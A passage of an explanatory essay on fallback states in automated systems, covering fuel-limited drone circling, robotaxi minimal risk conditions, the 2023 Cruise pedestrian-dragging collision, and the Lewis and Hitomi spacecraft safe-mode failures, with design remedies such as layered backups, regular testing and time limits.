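with the safety rule f > 0. Every aircraft that keeps circling now breaks the rule eventually, so a plan that ends in circling is never permanently safe. The recoverable states are those from which the aircraft can still reach a runway and land. For example, a drone with 30 kg of fuel that burns 40 kg an hour, and needs 10 kg to reach a runway and land, can circle for 30 minutes.

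Whether 30 minutes is enough depends on how quickly an operator responds, and as with computing delays, the worst case matters more than the average. If response times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 minutes, about 5% of them exceed 30 minutes. With enough fuel to circle for an hour, only 0.25% of responses would come too late.

Machines differ a lot in what waiting does to them:

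| State after the switch | What gets worse with time | What ends the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Car parked at the kerb | Almost nothing | No urgent action needed |
| Car stopped in a traffic lane | More vehicles approach that could hit it | Driving or towing it away |
| Aircraft circling | Fuel runs out | Landing |
| Crane halted with its load in the air | Wind and brake wear can make the load move or fall | Lowering the load |
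| Insulin pump switched off | Blood sugar rises | Restarting the insulin |

The risk to a car in a traffic lane grows roughly in proportion to the time it spends there. If another vehicle has a 1% chance of hitting it each hour, the risk is about 0.17% over ten minutes and 9.6% over ten hours.

Stopping a machine in the middle of an operation can be worse than letting it finish. The backup controller in Phan and colleagues' artificial pancreas prevents an overdose by turning the insulin pump off, but a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without any insulin. Turning the pump off is therefore a good fallback only if someone or something restarts it in time.

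### The minimal risk condition

For automated vehicles, the usual final state is the *minimal risk condition*, the stable stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that SAE J3016, the engineering document that defines the term, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible, and the document states that safety is outside its scope.

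The robotaxi company Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, used different stops for different failures. Cruise (2024) sets out its scale in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission:

| Level | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Finish the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
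| 3 | Degraded performance | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually to a stop while steering away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in its lane |

The scale is sensible because a car that can barely drive shouldn't search for a parking space. But it also means the most badly damaged cars stop in the most exposed places and depend most on quick help.

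International rules now cover fully driverless vehicles as well as the lane keeping systems described earlier. A UN vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, give the date as 24 June and expect Canada to update its own vehicle standards over the coming years.

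The main principle of the January draft, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), is that an automated driving system must be free of unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This is a stricter test of a fallback than the SAE definition. For example, a careful driver whose car was failing would avoid stopping across a fire station exit, even though the car would be stable there. But the principle alone doesn't specify how long a car may stand in a traffic lane.

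A May amendment to the drafts, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is more modest than "minimal" and more accurate, since a stop can reduce one risk and create another. The June changes to UN Regulation No. 185, one of the new rules, also amended its fallback requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

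### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent's analysis, which is part of Cruise's filing, gives this sequence, with times measured from the robotaxi's impact:

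| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | Uneven wheel rotation puts it into a degraded state |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7.7 mph. Koopman cites a figure of up to 100 feet for the full manoeuvre, but the software stopped early because of the uneven wheel rotation. The software never recognised that a person was under the car.

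The software was set to pull over after a side impact, or to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal one. It classified this collision as a side impact. To locate an impact, it used the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact. At that moment the car's lidar sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane.

This mistake alone wouldn't have moved the car, because it was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. But the software's map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly, so the software rejected the stopping place and looked for another one. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the pull-over worked as designed but relied on incorrect information about the situation.

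The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

The reports are less clear about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. According to Exponent's summary, the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman, citing the body of the same analysis, says that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact. She was then 21.5 feet ahead and the car was moving at 18.4 mph, so stopping in time required a deceleration of about 5.2 m/s² with no delay, or 6.9 m/s² with a delay of 0.2 seconds. Braking that hard is possible on a dry road. The dragging was much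 easier to prevent, because the car only had to stay where it was.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered all 950 units of its driverless software. The company estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles, so at those rates the chance of at least one such collision was between about 5% and 39%. One collision is therefore consistent with the estimate, but it makes the lower rate harder to believe. Cruise said that with its software update, the car would have stayed where it was.

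The update corrected the response to this situation, but the general weakness is leaving one safe stop for a better one. The first stop was already a minimal risk condition in the ordinary sense. Moving again was safe only if the software could rule out a person under or beside the car, and the car had just hit something that the software treated as a possible pedestrian. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should wait whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds about 1 in 10,000.

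Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff after any detected collision. In this case, staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. A ten-second wait would have barely delayed other traffic and would have given them a chance to stop it. Koopman suggests the designers may have favoured moving quickly because robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic had drawn heavy criticism.

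### Stopped cars and emergency crews

That criticism was fair. Koopman describes many incidents before the collision in which Cruise's cars interfered with emergency crews or blocked streets. San Francisco officials repeatedly objected at public hearings. Waymo had the same problem when one of its stalled cars delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout.

A robotaxi stopped in front of an ambulance may satisfy every rule in its monitor, because it isn't hitting anything and can stay where it is indefinitely. But it may be harming a patient several streets away who isn't included in the car's model. Engineers could add a rule requiring the car to leave room for emergency vehicles, but a car that had stopped because it couldn't drive safely might be unable to obey it.

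Emergency crews can also need a car to stay where it is. Eight minutes after the Cruise collision, crews at the scene asked the company's remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the pedestrian. A rule that made every stopped car move aside for a fire engine would have been dangerous here. The crews knew what the car should do, so fleet operators need to give responders at the scene a quick way to control it.

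Texas responded to similar problems with new regulations in 2026. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the rules, which followed incidents of robotaxis blocking first responders, require licensing and emergency response plans and strengthen fleet oversight. Requiring a response plan makes sense because a car that can't move by itself will stay in the way until someone moves it. The plan's value depends on how quickly that happens when many cars need help at once.

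Larger fleets will probably encounter more unusual situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, which now operate in 15 US cities, keep encountering situations they have no scripted response for. Stopping is often the only fallback left, but these are the situations in which engineers have had the least opportunity to check that stopping is safe.

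### Spacecraft safe modes

A spacecraft normally responds to a serious fault by entering a *safe mode*, in which it stops its scientific work, turns its solar panels towards the sun and waits for instructions. Safe modes are good natural tests of backup controllers because they are simple, they are rarely used, and nobody can reach the spacecraft to help if they fail.

#### Lewis

NASA's Lewis satellite, built by TRW, went into orbit on 23 August 1997, and its operators lost contact three days later. TRW's specification required the safe mode to hold the satellite in a safe position for at least 72 hours without help. The Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board (1998) found that the safe mode's design was flawed and that the operators relied on it without proof.

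In safe mode, the Lewis satellite pointed one of its axes at the sun and used small thrusters to hold that orientation. Its only active gyroscope measured rotation about the other two axes. The control system therefore couldn't detect a spin about the axis that pointed at the sun, and a slight imbalance between the thrusters could start one.

That was also the worst axis to spin about. An object's *moment of inertia* about an axis is its resistance to changes in rotation about that axis. A spin about the axis with the largest or smallest moment is steady, but a spin about the middle one is unstable, which is why a phone twists when you flip it end over end. If the three moments are I₁ < I₂ < I₃ and the object spins at rate Ω about the middle axis, a small uncorrected wobble grows exponentially at the rate

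Ω √[(I₃ − I₂)(I₂ − I₁)/(I₁I₃)].

For moments in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, this is about 0.58Ω. At one degree per second, the wobble grows tenfold in less than four minutes. At a hundredth of that speed, it takes more than six hours, so a satellite spinning very slowly can look stable for a long time.

The operators watched Lewis for four hours in safe mode and then went off duty. The wobble grew while they were away, and the thrusters fired more and more to correct it. The onboard computer was programmed to disable thrusters after excessive firing, and it shut down the main set and then the spare set. The satellite turned its solar panels almost edge-on to the sun. When the operators returned, the battery was 72% discharged. At the next and last contact, it was 82% discharged.

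Engineers had simulated Lewis's safe mode for about twice the required 72 hours, but with perfectly balanced thrusters and no initial spin. They also assumed the final orbit of 523 kilometres, but Lewis was still at 300 kilometres, where drag was higher. A test with real hardware lasted only 100 minutes. The design came from an earlier satellite that had pointed a stable axis at the sun, so its good record was weak evidence for Lewis. The board found that engineers on a similar commercial spacecraft had discovered the instability by analysis and used more than one gyroscope in safe mode.

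#### Hitomi

Japan's space agency, JAXA, lost the X-ray telescope Hitomi on 26 March 2016. Its *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) traces the loss to a small error in the main control system, followed by a much larger one in the backup.

After Hitomi turned towards a new target, its software estimated that it was rotating at 21.7 degrees an hour when it was still. The software used the *reaction wheels*, which spin to turn a satellite, to cancel this imaginary rotation, and so made Hitomi rotate at about that speed. A star camera was giving the correct orientation, but the software rejected the camera's readings because they differed from its own estimate by more than one degree.

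Hitomi was initially rotating so slowly that one full turn would take more than 16 hours. The satellite lost solar power but held together for about six hours, while its reaction wheels slowly approached their limit. The software then switched to a safe mode that used thrusters, which made Hitomi spin faster until its solar panels broke off. JAXA estimates that the panels would break at about 150 degrees per second, roughly 25,000 times the original speed.

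The cause was a table of thruster settings with six wrong signs. JAXA illustrates the effect with simplified numbers. To slow a positive rotation, the software should fire thrusters 2 and 4 for 100 units of time each. The wrong signs gave firing times of

(0, −100, 0, −100).

To save fuel, the software then subtracted the smallest value from all four. Subtracting −100 gives

(100, 0, 100, 0),

so thrusters 1 and 3 fired and made the rotation faster. The software responded by requesting a stronger correction, which again fired the wrong pair.

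Operators had sent these settings to Hitomi on 28 February, after the satellite extended a long boom, which changed its mass distribution. The person who prepared the table didn't know that the negative numbers had to be made positive, and the software tool had no manual. A colleague was asked verbally to run a simulation but wasn't told that the new settings needed checking, and nobody verified the result. The error went unnoticed for 27 days because Hitomi didn't need its thruster safe mode.

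The designers' wish to avoid false alarms also contributed. They decided against a separate sun sensor to trigger safe mode, partly because its narrow field of view could have led to unnecessary interruptions of observations. JAXA says a sensor with a wider view could have triggered a gentler safe mode that used the wheels. The satellite would then have reset its faulty estimate without firing a thruster.

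#### What these failures have in common

The Cruise and Lewis backups suited the emergencies their designers expected. Pulling over is a good response to a minor side collision, and Lewis's safe mode worked in a simulation with balanced thrusters. Each backup failed in a situation its designers hadn't modelled. Hitomi is a partial exception, because its reversed settings would have been dangerous in any emergency that required the thrusters.

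All three problems were harder to find because the backups were rarely used. If the main controller's settings had contained the same wrong signs, Hitomi's operators would probably have noticed the first time the spacecraft turned. An error in a backup can go unnoticed until an emergency, when there is little time to correct it.

The problem also affects recent missions. NASA's Lunar Trailblazer failed a day after its launch in February 2025, when software pointed its solar panels directly away from the sun. NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026) reports that a review panel also blamed many wrong actions by the onboard fault-management system.

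### Making the final state more reliable

#### Several backups

Besides reducing false alarms, as described earlier, having several backups means that if one makes things worse after a switch, a simpler one can take over. *The NEAR Rendezvous* describes a spacecraft that survived this way in 1998, after an engine burn aborted on the approach to an asteroid and the spacecraft began to move erratically. Its lowest safe mode, the simplest backup, eventually stabilised it, but only after 27 hours without communication, thousands of thruster firings and the loss of 29 kg of fuel.

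The Cruise collision also gives this approach some support, since a second safety function ended the dragging early. But Cruise already had several backups, and the accident happened because the software chose the wrong one. More backups don't help if they all rely on the same mistaken description of the situation. After a collision, it is safer for the car to stay put unless the software has good evidence for moving.

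#### Regular exercise

Regular tests can find faults in a backup before it is needed in an emergency. Suppose a backup develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average. If nobody tests it, the chance that it is broken after five years is 39%. If engineers test it every month, using a test that detects every fault, and repair anything they find, it is broken only about 0.4% of the time.

Hitomi is strong evidence for testing after every change. When JAXA later simulated the wrong settings, the simulated satellite spun faster, so the same test in February would very probably have caught the error. Simulation is also the right first test, because a live test of those settings could have damaged the satellite. The F-16's automatic recovery is a more encouraging example, because it was activated thousands of times in tests before it entered service.

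The safe mode on Lewis ran successfully in orbit for four hours, but it had to work for 72, so the short test was misleading. A useful test lasts long enough for slow problems to appear, or starts from a state where they have already begun. It also includes unusual conditions, such as unbalanced thrusters or a person under the car.

#### A time limit on each safe state

Designers can also limit how long the machine may rely on each safe state. The drone in the earlier example could circle for up to 30 minutes and then land at the nearest suitable site, whether or not an operator had replied. The safety proof needs only a small change. Let s be the number of cycles left, which falls by one each cycle (s⁺ = s − 1). The state is recoverable only if the next fallback can still take over before s reaches zero. Only the last state in the chain has to stay safe forever, or until help is certain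 to arrive.

The limit on time between checks has to allow for the safe state failing. Lewis's operators relied on the 72-hour requirement when they left the satellite unattended for nine or twelve hours (the board's report gives both figures). But once its panels turned away from the sun, the battery could last only a few hours. A limit based on the battery would have required much more frequent checks, and also better radio coverage, because the ground stations had a planned gap of seven hours each day.

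Moving may still be wrong when a time limit runs out. A car that may have a person underneath shouldn't drive off just because nobody has answered for ten seconds. Its software should call for more help instead. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors alerted the city's emergency dispatchers after the collision. A bystander called them two minutes later.
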